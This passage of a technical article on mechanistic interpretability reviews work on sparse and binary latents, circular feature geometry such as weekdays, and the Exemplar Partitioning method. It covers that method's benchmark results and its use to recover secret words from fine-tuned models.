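To test whether the codes mattered, Garg and colleagues found the most influential word in each review and removed the direction of that word's code from the vector for the whole text. For RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned to classify these reviews, a classifier's accuracy fell from about 87% to 6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the removal mostly reversed the classifier's answers. For Llama-2-7B, which had no such fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 13%. A single direction can therefore dominate a decision in one model and matter much less in another. The second network's predictions also didn't depend on the codes alone, because it had access to the original activations.

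Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, kept several latents per token but made them on/off, like codes. They worked mainly with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The on/off latents were easier to describe on average, but they harmed the language model's predictions more than ordinary latents did. In one layer of a small model, some on/off latents were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information previously carried by weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. When they weighted latents by how often they fire, the on/off latents were no longer easier to describe. In a single run on a larger model, however, the on/off latents were still easier to describe even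 with the weighting.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, before each MLP layer, replaces the residual stream's vector with a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. The MLP layer therefore receives only those features, however many components contributed to the stream. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model matched an ordinary transformer's loss but took an estimated 8–14 times as much compute to train. The weights in the sum can be negative, and the positive and negative sides of one direction usually had unrelated meanings, like the opposed features in the toy network, so even a label for a single direction would have to specify the sign.

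Leaving out the part of an activation that a list of concepts can't express can lower a model's accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose final activation is a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. Without the remainder, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, was about 31% instead of 36%.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models from scratch on children's stories, with activations restricted from the start. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active affect the output. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about whether a text activated it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

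They varied the number of active neurons $K$ from 8 to 64 and the width multiplier $M$ from 1 to 64, and also trained models with no limit on active neurons. The loss approximately followed

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, going from eight active neurons to one would raise the loss by only about 3%. But one active neuron is well outside the tested range, and in the widest models more neurons stopped firing altogether as $K$ fell. Individual predictions also depended on several neurons. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model needed 11 neurons across its layers to give "eat" at least 95% of its usual probability. The median for 15 other examples was 12.

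Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary, dense MLP layer to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One label per neuron worked well for the sparse layer, but those labels would not fit the neurons of a dense layer trained to do the same job.

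## Days of the week: one concept that needs two dimensions

In the earlier sections, each feature had one direction and a single weight, but some concepts may need more than that. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. An activation can therefore be mostly about the day, even though no single direction describes it. Here, the dominant feature, whether it has one dimension or several, is the one that adds the longest vector to an activation.

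### Testing whether a feature splits into smaller ones

We could put any two unrelated features side by side and call them one two-dimensional feature. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it splits into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if the parts are statistically independent:

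$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

It is a *mixture* if, on some share $w$ of the inputs, only $a$ varies while $b$ stays at zero, and the remaining inputs don't overlap with these:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Latitude and longitude are roughly separable, because every place has both, but knowing one doesn't help much to predict the other. Dog breed is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because only one breed is present at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is *irreducible*.

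Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one number reveals about another, and it is zero for independent numbers. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points $f$ that fit inside a narrow straight band:

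$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

If two equally common features have perpendicular directions and are never active together, a band along one direction contains half the points, so the mixture index is at least 50%. If seven equally common days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, no band this narrow contains more than two corners, so the index is only 2/7, or 29%. The heptagon's separability index is about 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index, as the heptagon does.

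### Finding circles among SAE latents

A sparse autoencoder tends to spread many latents around a circle. Two latents could cover the whole plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With many latents, only the few nearest to an activation need to fire, and neighbouring latents have similar directions.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups with similar directions. They examined roughly half of the groups, reconstructing the activations from each group's latents alone and plotting the result along its main directions of variation. One group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. The main direction of variation was usually the strength of the whole feature, which changes the circle's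 radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The two indices support this selection only moderately. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 groups by one combination of the indices, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another combination put months 105th. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and found only days and months.

Such features may be rare, or the method may miss them. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* suggests that researchers may have found circles first because circles are easy to see in a flat plot. The method may also group latents wrongly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three latents for each of three concepts in Llama 3.1 8B: colours, days and temperature. Measures of which latents fire together grouped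 them correctly, but the similarity of their directions did not.

### Changing the day in the middle of a calculation

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, even though it has both circles.

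The researchers then edited the activation at the word for the starting day. They fitted a circle within its five main directions of variation and moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions, so only the circle still identified a day in that activation. The number of days to add remained available at another token.

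In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score ended up 2.58 above the original's on average, which means odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour. The plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well, with a difference of 2.01, and carried over better to other layers. In layer 6, the layer-8 SAE plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the directly fitted plane had almost no effect.

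So for this task, a two-dimensional description of the starting day can replace the activation at that word. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers suggested that it determines the day from the angle.

### What the strongest latent loses

Place Monday at 0° on a circle of radius 1, with each later day another 51.4° around it. Suppose an SAE has seven latents, one pointing at each day, and a latent's weight is the dot product of its direction with the activation, or zero if that is negative. Compare two activations, one 20° after Monday and one 20° before it:

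| Latent | 20° after Monday | 20° before Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0 | 0.12 |
| Sunday | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Monday | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tuesday | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Wednesday | 0.12 | 0 |
| Thursday, Friday | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the strongest latent is Monday, with the same weight. It gives the nearest day and accounts for 88% of the squared length, but it doesn't show which side of Monday the activation is on.

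The labels also omit the order of the days. On the circle, "two days later" is a turn of 102.9° from any starting point. If we shuffled the days around the circle, each latent would still fire for its own day and keep its label, but the same turn would often lead to the wrong day. We need the latents' directions to recover the order. Monday's direction has a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday's, −0.22 with Wednesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. Apollo Research considers this order the important part of the discovery, and argues that even a perfect list of labelled features would omit it.

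Whether one feature can describe this activation depends on what counts as a feature. If a feature can be a plane, one is enough, with two numbers giving the position in it. If every feature must be a single direction, we need two perpendicular directions, and neither has a natural meaning on its own. For example, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A third option is to keep the label "Monday" and add local coordinates for the position around it, much as mixtures of factor analysers do.

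The order of the days matters for the arithmetic, but a model can calculate without rotating around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B converts the day or month to a number and adds in base 10. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into the activation for ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Only 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

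The sum has its own circles, and several are active together. One repeats every 10 numbers and gives the last digit, another repeats every 2 and separates odd from even, and others repeat every 5, 20, 50 or 100. A description that kept only the circle of period 10 could not distinguish 4 from 14, so even a two-dimensional feature can be insufficient on its own.

### Covering a circle with separate directions

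Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replies that we can probably understand any multi-dimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. It also distinguishes linearity from one-dimensionality, which earlier work had conflated. A representation is linear if its features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, even if some of those features have more than one dimension.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points spread around a circle. Each latent learned to fire on one arc. We calculate that if the latents were evenly spaced and their weights could vary, the nearest latent alone would explain 82% of the variance with 4 latents, 95% with 8 and 99.4% with 24. With enough latents, then, the nearest one can reconstruct any point almost perfectly by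 itself, giving L0 = 1, but only because the dictionary has a separate entry for every small arc.

Those entries could take the place of other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature was curved and dividing it ever more finely kept helping the SAE. An SAE with 100 million latents then found only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the distance from the centre also varied, extra latents stopped helping their SAEs early on. The cone shapes in GPT-2 suggest that this case may be more realistic.

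SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B divide curved features among multiple latents. Bhalla and colleagues coloured points in the space around the weekday circle by their strongest latent and found that different latents covered different days. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others followed the decade. The strongest latent alone would give either the last digit or the decade, but not both. They conclude that only the whole group of latents conveys the shape.

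A circle can also arise from separate features. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in their network of separate word features. That circle was already present in the word counts before any training, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. A circle of months is therefore weak evidence that a model treats "month" as one two-dimensional feature.

### Whether anything lies between the days

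Anthropic suggests testing whether the representation is continuous. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, this is evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the curves formed by such features match distances between the corresponding outputs.

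More recent experiments suggest otherwise. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next, as if there were seven separate states. The change was smoother when they edited layer 28, but that layer is close to the output, so little computation is left to sharpen the differences.

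They also looked for what the space between days might represent. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, similar to the effect of irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations midway between days either. Those activations stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the circle.

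If the days are separate states, keeping only the strongest day latent loses less information than the worked example suggests, because the model makes little use of positions between days. That latent still omits the order of the days and whatever else the activation contains. In the clock-time sentences, the main direction of variation at the weekday token followed the hour, and the day appeared only in the second and third directions, so naming only the day would miss the property that varied most.

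Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so other circles and curves may behave differently. A character count, for example, has many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model counts the characters already in the line.

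A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so one direction is nearly enough to predict it. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Ten learned features cover the curve. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Keeping only the stronger one would reduce 150 counts to ten ranges averaging 15 characters each, although probes can predict the count to within about five characters. The lost detail matters for the output, because changing the position in these six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

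## Exemplar Partitioning: regions labelled by their dominant feature

We could cut the circle of weekdays into seven arcs and label each one. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) similarly divides a model's whole activation space into regions, and each activation takes the label of the region it falls in. An activation's dominant feature is whatever the members of its region share most strongly. Rumbelow accepts that activations contain other features too, but argues that many uses of interpretability, such as detecting concepts or seeing what fine-tuning has changed, don't require separating these features. The regions provide good detectors for concepts in whole texts. But in the one dictionary tested for this, replacing each activation with a single region's direction lost about half of the variance and much of the information the model needs for its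 predictions.

### Building the regions

The method begins with a sample of activations. From these it computes a centre $\mu$, which is roughly their average. It then subtracts the centre from every activation and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\|a - \mu\|}$$

Activations in the residual stream share a large common component, which would make any two of them look alike if it were not removed. After the rescaling, the distance between two activations depends only on their directions. It is $1 - \phi(a) \cdot \phi(b)$, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

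The researcher then picks a percentile $p$, and the method sets the threshold distance so that about $p$ per cent of the pairs in the sample are closer together than this distance. A lower $p$ gives a smaller threshold and more regions.

The method then goes through a large collection of texts once. It compares each activation with the *exemplars*, stored activations that each anchor one region. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, the activation joins that exemplar's region. If not, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new regions. After that, every new activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar, even if that exemplar is beyond the threshold.

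Researchers can label a region by reading the texts that its members came from. They can also use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens the vector makes most likely. Each region has a *region mean*, the average direction of its members, which can be used in place of the exemplar.

Unlike in k-means, the threshold and the texts determine the number of regions, and the exemplars stay fixed. Rumbelow found that moving averages often drifted towards the overall average, producing huge regions that absorbed most of the activations. Building a dictionary of 5,796 regions took 3.6 million tokens, about 1,100 times fewer than the comparable Gemma Scope SAE needed.

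Because exemplars never move, the regions depend on the order in which activations arrive. Suppose three activations point at 0°, 40° and 60° in a plane, and the threshold corresponds to an angle of 45°. If they arrive in that order, the activation at 40° joins the region started by the one at 0°, and the activation at 60° starts a second region. If the activation at 40° arrives first, the other two join its region, so there is only one region.

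To see how much this matters, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from the same texts in different orders, at each of three thresholds, and matched up their regions. Regions with many closely aligned members were the most reproducible. For a region with $n$ members, the score

$$D = \log_{10}(n c^2), \qquad c = \frac{\|\sum \phi(a)\|}{n}$$

predicted reproducibility fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.68. The coherence $c$ is 1 if all the members point the same way and falls as they spread out. In the fifth of regions with the highest scores, the matched region means had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83. In the lowest fifth it was 0.59 to 0.62. Even 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, so a region in one dictionary may differ noticeably from its counterpart in another.

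Coherence also measures how well a single vector can describe a region. If the coherence is $c$, the plain average of the region's rescaled members reproduces a fraction $c^2$ of their squared length. At a coherence of 0.7, the average would miss about half of that squared length.

The number of regions roughly indicates how clearly activations fall into groups. If they formed 100 tight, equally common groups, about 1% of pairs would come from the same group, and $p = 1$ would produce about 100 regions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $p = 1$ produced 20,295 regions. Either most of the groups are very rare, or many of the boundaries separate activations that have no natural gaps between them.

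Either a new feature or a new combination of existing features can start a new region, so more regions don't necessarily mean more features. Rumbelow ran three kinds of text through Gemma-2-2B, using the same threshold for all three within each layer. In layer 20, chat produced 89 regions, maths 54 and code 42. Chat could contain more features than code, or it could combine a similar number in more ways.

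### Why the heaviest feature comes first

Rumbelow argues that coarse regions group activations by their heaviest feature, and that finer ones split these groups by lighter features. We can see why by returning to an activation with weights 6, 3 and 2. Suppose every activation contains one of four colours with weight 6, one of four shapes with weight 3 and one of four textures with weight 2, all with perpendicular directions. The squared length is always 49, and the distance between two activations depends only on which properties differ:

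| What differs | Distance |
|---|---|
| Texture | 4/49 = 0.08 |
| Shape | 9/49 = 0.18 |
| Shape and texture | 13/49 = 0.27 |
| Colour | 36/49 = 0.73 |
| Colour and shape | 45/49 = 0.92 |
| All three | 1 |

These figures leave out the centring. If all 64 combinations are equally common, centring multiplies every distance by 4/3 and doesn't change the grouping.

A threshold between 0.27 and 0.73 gives four regions, one for each colour. A threshold between 0.08 and 0.18 gives 16, one for each coloured shape, and a threshold below 0.08 gives 64, one for each combination of colour, shape and texture. But no threshold gives one region for each texture. Two activations that share only a texture are 0.92 apart, so a threshold high enough to merge them would also merge activations that share only a colour or only a shape.

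Lighter features appear only as subdivisions of heavier ones. At the finest level, each texture is spread over 16 regions, even though the activations represent it with a single direction. A researcher could still find it by comparing the right regions. Subtracting the mean for "smooth red circle" from the mean for "rough red circle" cancels the colour and the shape, leaving only the two textures. A region's own label often describes only what its members share most strongly, so Rumbelow proposes labelling neighbouring regions by such contrasts, but has not tested this.

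"Dominant" here means dominant among the features that vary across the collection of texts, so which feature is dominant depends on the texts used. If every text is in English and the feature for English always has weight 10, that feature becomes part of the centre and disappears when the method subtracts the centre. If half the texts are in French, language may determine the coarsest split.

Many features with small weights can also contribute more to an activation's squared length than one feature with a large weight. Ten properties with weight 2 contribute 40, compared with 36 for a colour with weight 6. Two red activations that differ in all ten properties would then be further apart than a red and a blue one that agree on all ten. A region could form around such a group of properties, and a label that named only one of them would leave out most of what the region's activations share.

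Comparing regions with SAE latents is one way to check whether each region corresponds to a single feature. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow took the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region's direction and measured their overlap, from 0 to 1, with the top tokens for each latent of a Gemma Scope SAE. With 203 regions, about one in five had a latent with an overlap score above 0.5. With 20,295 regions, using their means, about one in nine did. Most regions therefore have no close counterpart among the latents. This is consistent with many regions representing combinations of features, but SAE latents can also mix or split features, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is closer to the model's own features.

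### Prompts with two colours

A small experiment tests the argument about heavy and light features on real activations. Rumbelow wrote prompts of the form "{n} ({c1}) {c2}", such as "40 (blue) red", with a number from 0 to 99 and two different colours. The colours were red, blue and yellow, which give six ordered pairs, and each pair had 50 prompts. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at the final token. That token is the second colour, so we would expect that colour to be heavy and the one in brackets to be light.

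The results use the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how similar two groupings of the same prompts are. It checks, for every pair of prompts, whether both groupings put the pair together or both separate it. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that match only as often as expected by chance score about 0.

| Regions | Agreement with the final colour | Agreement with the six colour pairs | Percentile $p$ |
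|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 | 18 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 | 16 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 | 10 |

With three regions, the method grouped the prompts perfectly by final colour. The 0.567 in that row is the score that a perfect grouping by final colour gets against the six pairs, so it doesn't indicate any mistakes. With seven regions, the method separated the colour pairs almost perfectly. With 29, it split the pairs further, presumably by the number at the start of the prompt.

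The regions did not group the prompts by the colour in brackets at any setting. In a second version of the experiment, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse dictionary had two regions, one for prompts whose final colour was red and one for prompts whose final colour was blue. The finer dictionary had four, and yellow prompts occupied two of them, "(yellow) red" and "(yellow) blue". No single region included all the prompts that mentioned yellow, though the activations clearly contained information about it.

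Even the separation into pairs can be less clean than the scores suggest. Rumbelow searched for a threshold that gave exactly six regions and found one at $p = 21.5$. The saved examples for the region closest to "(blue) red" included "76 (yellow) red". The centres of these two groups are only 0.16 apart, so a slightly different exemplar could put a prompt on the wrong side of the boundary.

The background colour does show up if we look beyond the nearest region. In the dictionary with three regions, the second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets, and the furthest matched the colour missing from the prompt. For example, if the final colour has weight 3 and the other has weight 1, the prompt "(blue) red" gives (3, 1, 0) in the order red, blue, yellow. The average for final red is (3, 0.5, 0.5), for final blue (0.5, 3, 0.5), and for final yellow (0.5, 0.5, 3). Before centring,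 the prompt's cosine similarities to these averages are 0.97, 0.46 and 0.21, which puts blue second.

This works because blue has its own region, formed from prompts where blue is the final colour. When yellow is never the final colour, the coarse dictionary has only a red and a blue region. "(yellow) red" and "(blue) red" should then both have red as the nearest region and blue as the second, so we can't distinguish them by their rankings. Similarly, if the coarse regions all stand for colours, we wouldn't be able to tell from the ranking of the other colours whether an object is a circle or a square.

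The exact distances contain more information than their ranking. For a large dictionary, the distances to all the exemplars could determine the activation's direction. With 20,295 exemplars in a space of 2,304 dimensions, there are about nine times as many distances as unknown coordinates. But describing an activation by 20,295 distances is very different from describing it by a single feature. Rumbelow also points out that an activation near regions A and B isn't necessarily the sum of A and B.

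### Detecting a concept with one region

The method's best result is on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in texts. It uses 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. The texts without the concept include Gemma's answers to unrelated requests and harder examples that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about roots in mathematics, a harder example might mention the roots of a plant.

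Rumbelow looked for one region to detect each concept in layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. A text's score for a region is the highest cosine similarity between the region's vector and any activation in the text. For each concept, Rumbelow kept the region that best separated 72 texts with the concept from 72 without it, then tested that region on 36 new texts of each kind.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the 500 concepts. AUROC, called AUC in the PRISM experiments, is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

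| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | To compute a direction | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | To train a direction | 0.946 |
| 5,796 regions, using region means | To choose a region | 0.937 |
| Classifier based on word counts | To train the classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE, best latent | To choose a latent | 0.911 |
| 226 regions, using region means | To choose a region | 0.889 |
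| 5,796 regions, using exemplars | To choose a region | 0.832 |
| SAE, latent the concept was named after | None | 0.755 |

Pairing each of the 36 texts of one kind with each of the 36 of the other gives 1,296 pairs per concept. An AUROC of 0.937 means that about 82 of these pairs are in the wrong order, compared with about 115 for the best SAE latent. The paper's first version, from May 2026, reported an AUROC of 0.881 at the same percentile, below the SAE's score.

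The region means did so well partly because they resemble the best supervised directions. The detector in the table's top row subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. A region mean is computed by subtracting the overall centre from each member, rescaling the results and averaging them. If a region's members mostly express the concept, the two directions should be close. At $p = 1$, using the exemplar instead of the region mean lowered the score to 0.832. An exemplar is a single real activation with all its incidental features, many of which averaging removes.

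This result doesn't show that one label per token is enough. The score is a graded similarity to a chosen direction, so a token contributes to it even if its nearest exemplar belongs to another region. The dictionary with 226 regions has fewer than half as many regions as there are concepts, so many concepts have to share a detector, yet it still averages 0.889. A shared region can separate each of its concepts from unrelated texts even if its label doesn't identify any one of them. To test the labels, one would assign each token only to its nearest region, then count how often the chosen region appears in texts with and without the concept.

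Several things also complicate the comparison with SAEs. Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, since none were available for the instruction-tuned version. Rumbelow built the regions on the instruction-tuned version, which is the one the benchmark tests. An SAE latent's score is exactly zero whenever it doesn't fire, so many texts can tie, whereas cosine similarities almost never tie. A classifier that only counts words reaches 0.931 on the benchmark, which Wu and colleagues attribute to regularities in texts written by language models. A good score may therefore not require a detailed understanding of the activations.

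### What a single region leaves out

Other tests measure how much of an activation's information remains when we keep only its region. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled a set of tests for SAEs, and Rumbelow applied several of them to the dictionary of 203 regions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Choosing one of 203 regions conveys at most 7.7 bits, while the original activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

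For the reconstruction tests, the description of an activation also includes a strength. The method picks the most similar region vector $b$ and calculates

$$\hat a = \mu + \max\big((a - \mu) \cdot b,\, 0\big)\, b$$

Exemplar Partitioning acts as a dictionary with one active element and an adjustable weight. It explained 50% of the variance using exemplars and 53% using region means. Representing each activation by a single cluster centre explained more of the variance in Pythia-70M, but those clusterings used thousands of centres, and activations with very large norms may have inflated their scores.

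The reconstructions had a large effect on the model's predictions. They scored 0.46 with exemplars and 0.52 with region means, on a scale where 0 is as bad as setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 0.982 on a similar scale. Some of the reconstructions' score may come from the centre $\mu$ alone, which is included in every reconstruction and contains no information about the particular token.

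RAVEL, another of the tests, measures whether researchers can edit one attribute of an activation and leave the others alone. For example, they try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris. To do this, they transfer selected parts of the description of "Tokyo" to "Paris". The *cause* score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the *isolation* score measures how well the edit preserves the others. The final score is the average of the two.

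The 203 regions had cause scores of only 0.05 to 0.06 and isolation scores of 0.49 to 0.53, which average 0.28 to 0.29. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a method trained specifically for the task. Nearly all of the regions' average comes from the isolation score, which measures whether other attributes stayed the same. They easily do when the edits rarely work.

We would expect weak editing when each token is described by only one region. An edit can swap the whole region for another, but it can't change the country and keep the language, because the description has no separate parts for them. With so few regions, Paris and Tokyo may even fall into the same one, in which case an edit can transfer only the strength. Rumbelow reports RAVEL and the reconstruction tests only for this small dictionary, so finer dictionaries might do better.

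The remaining test uses probes to predict properties of texts, such as the language, the topic of a news story or the profession of the person in a biography. Here, the description contains only the region, without a strength. A probe with access to all 203 regions was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a probe on the raw activations. Finer dictionaries narrowed the gap:

| Regions | Probe accuracy as a share of raw-activation accuracy |
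|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These percentages understate the losses because guessing alone gets some answers right. On a task where guessing gives 50%, an accuracy of 78.6% would keep 62% of the raw probe's advantage over guessing. The largest dictionary, at 90.5% of the raw accuracy (about 86.8%), would keep 80% of that advantage.

The probes also combine information from all of a text's tokens, since they receive the fraction that fall into each region. This is much like a word count, with regions in place of words, and weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose each token's region indicated the right one of two answers only 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote over 128 tokens, the maximum length in these tests, would be right about 99% of the time. Tokens in real texts aren't independent, so the improvement would be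 smaller, but 90.5% still describes what a whole text's labels preserve together.

Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on the raw activations of an untrained Pythia-1B reached 84%, compared with 94% after training. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so these tasks must depend heavily on which tokens appear in the text. The regions' scores of 79% to 87% are in the same range as the untrained model's 84%, which is another reason for caution, although the models differ.

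Rumbelow also tested probes that could use only one region. These probes scored 0.641 with exemplars, while probes that used one coordinate of the raw activation scored 0.652. The small gap is little evidence of how much a region preserves, because a single raw coordinate is a weak comparison. Researchers don't expect residual stream coordinates to have separate meanings, and Karvonen and colleagues found that, for every SAE they tested, a single latent did significantly better than one coordinate.

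### Finding a hidden word

Sometimes the dominant feature may be what a researcher is looking for. Rumbelow examined 21 language models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. Each fine-tuned model and the original model processed the same prompts, and the activations came from two token positions at the start of the reply, before any hints. Rumbelow looked for regions that only the fine-tuned model's activations entered, then decoded these regions into lists of tokens.

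For 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the first four tokens decoded from one of the new regions. For "book" and "song", the decoded tokens were related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting those two, the method succeeded for 19 models. It failed for "rock" and "salt", even when Rumbelow tried six other layers.

The new regions didn't depend on the secret, but Rumbelow chose which one to report by looking for the secret among the decoded words, which made the right region easier to find. Under a stricter rule, limited to the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the fine-tuned model, the secret was among the first four tokens in 13 of the 21 models. This rule failed for "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", although other regions in those models revealed the word.

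Rumbelow also gave the words from the highest-ranked region to another model that was guessing the secret. This helped with "gold", "smile" and "moon" but hurt with "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the region decoded to "Sure" and "OK", common ways to begin a reply. That label may be accurate, since the model was about to start its answer, but it isn't the feature the researcher wanted. For "flag", the guessing model often guessed "banner".

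The reported region was also much larger in some models than in others. It contained at least 240 of the fine-tuned model's activations in 13 models, and between 5 and 75 in the other eight. For "cloud", the region that revealed the secret had just five activations, so a researcher who looked only at the largest regions would have missed it.

The layer also matters. When the secret word was "gold", it was the top or second token in layers 28, 32 and 36, but in layer 40 it ranked below 89,000 others. The model might still represent the word in layer 40, but the token it is about to produce may dominate the activation so close to the output.

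### When one concept is spread over many regions

Riya Tyagi, who has worked on clustering text embeddings, questions whether such regions can capture a whole concept. Ideally, one region would contain every activation that expresses happiness and nothing else. But one region might represent happiness together with yellow and sunshine, and another happiness together with delicious food. Each would separate happy texts from sad ones without containing happiness in general. Detection scores wouldn't reveal this, because Rumbelow chose the best region for each concept, so the scores show only that one good detector exists. Tyagi suggests collecting many new activations related to a concept and checking how many of them lie close to the chosen region.

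Rumbelow replies that the scattered regions might be correct. A model could have learned two separate representations of happiness, and a method that forced them together would give a tidier but inaccurate description of the model. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Tyagi agrees that a model could have two representations, but answers that a preference for sparsity only assumes that each input activates few features, not that concepts make sense to people. One of Tyagi's proposals is to space the exemplars further apart, so that each activation used to build the dictionary is close to at most one of them.

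The examples with colours and textures support Tyagi's concern. Each texture had one direction, yet the finest dictionary divided it among 16 regions. In the experiment with real activations, prompts containing "(yellow)" ended up in two regions because their final colours differed. Partitioning can therefore split up a concept that the model represents in only one way. It would also split the concept if the model had several representations of it, so the regions alone can't show which is the case.

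An intervention could help distinguish the two cases. Researchers could take the difference between happy and unhappy activations about sunshine, add it to activations about food, and see whether the model writes more happily about food. If it does, the two regions probably share a direction for happiness. Rumbelow also considers causal tests the best evidence, but calls the results so far "by no means conclusive" and doesn't yet know whether the method solves the problem.

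## Mixtures of factor analysers: a region plus an offset

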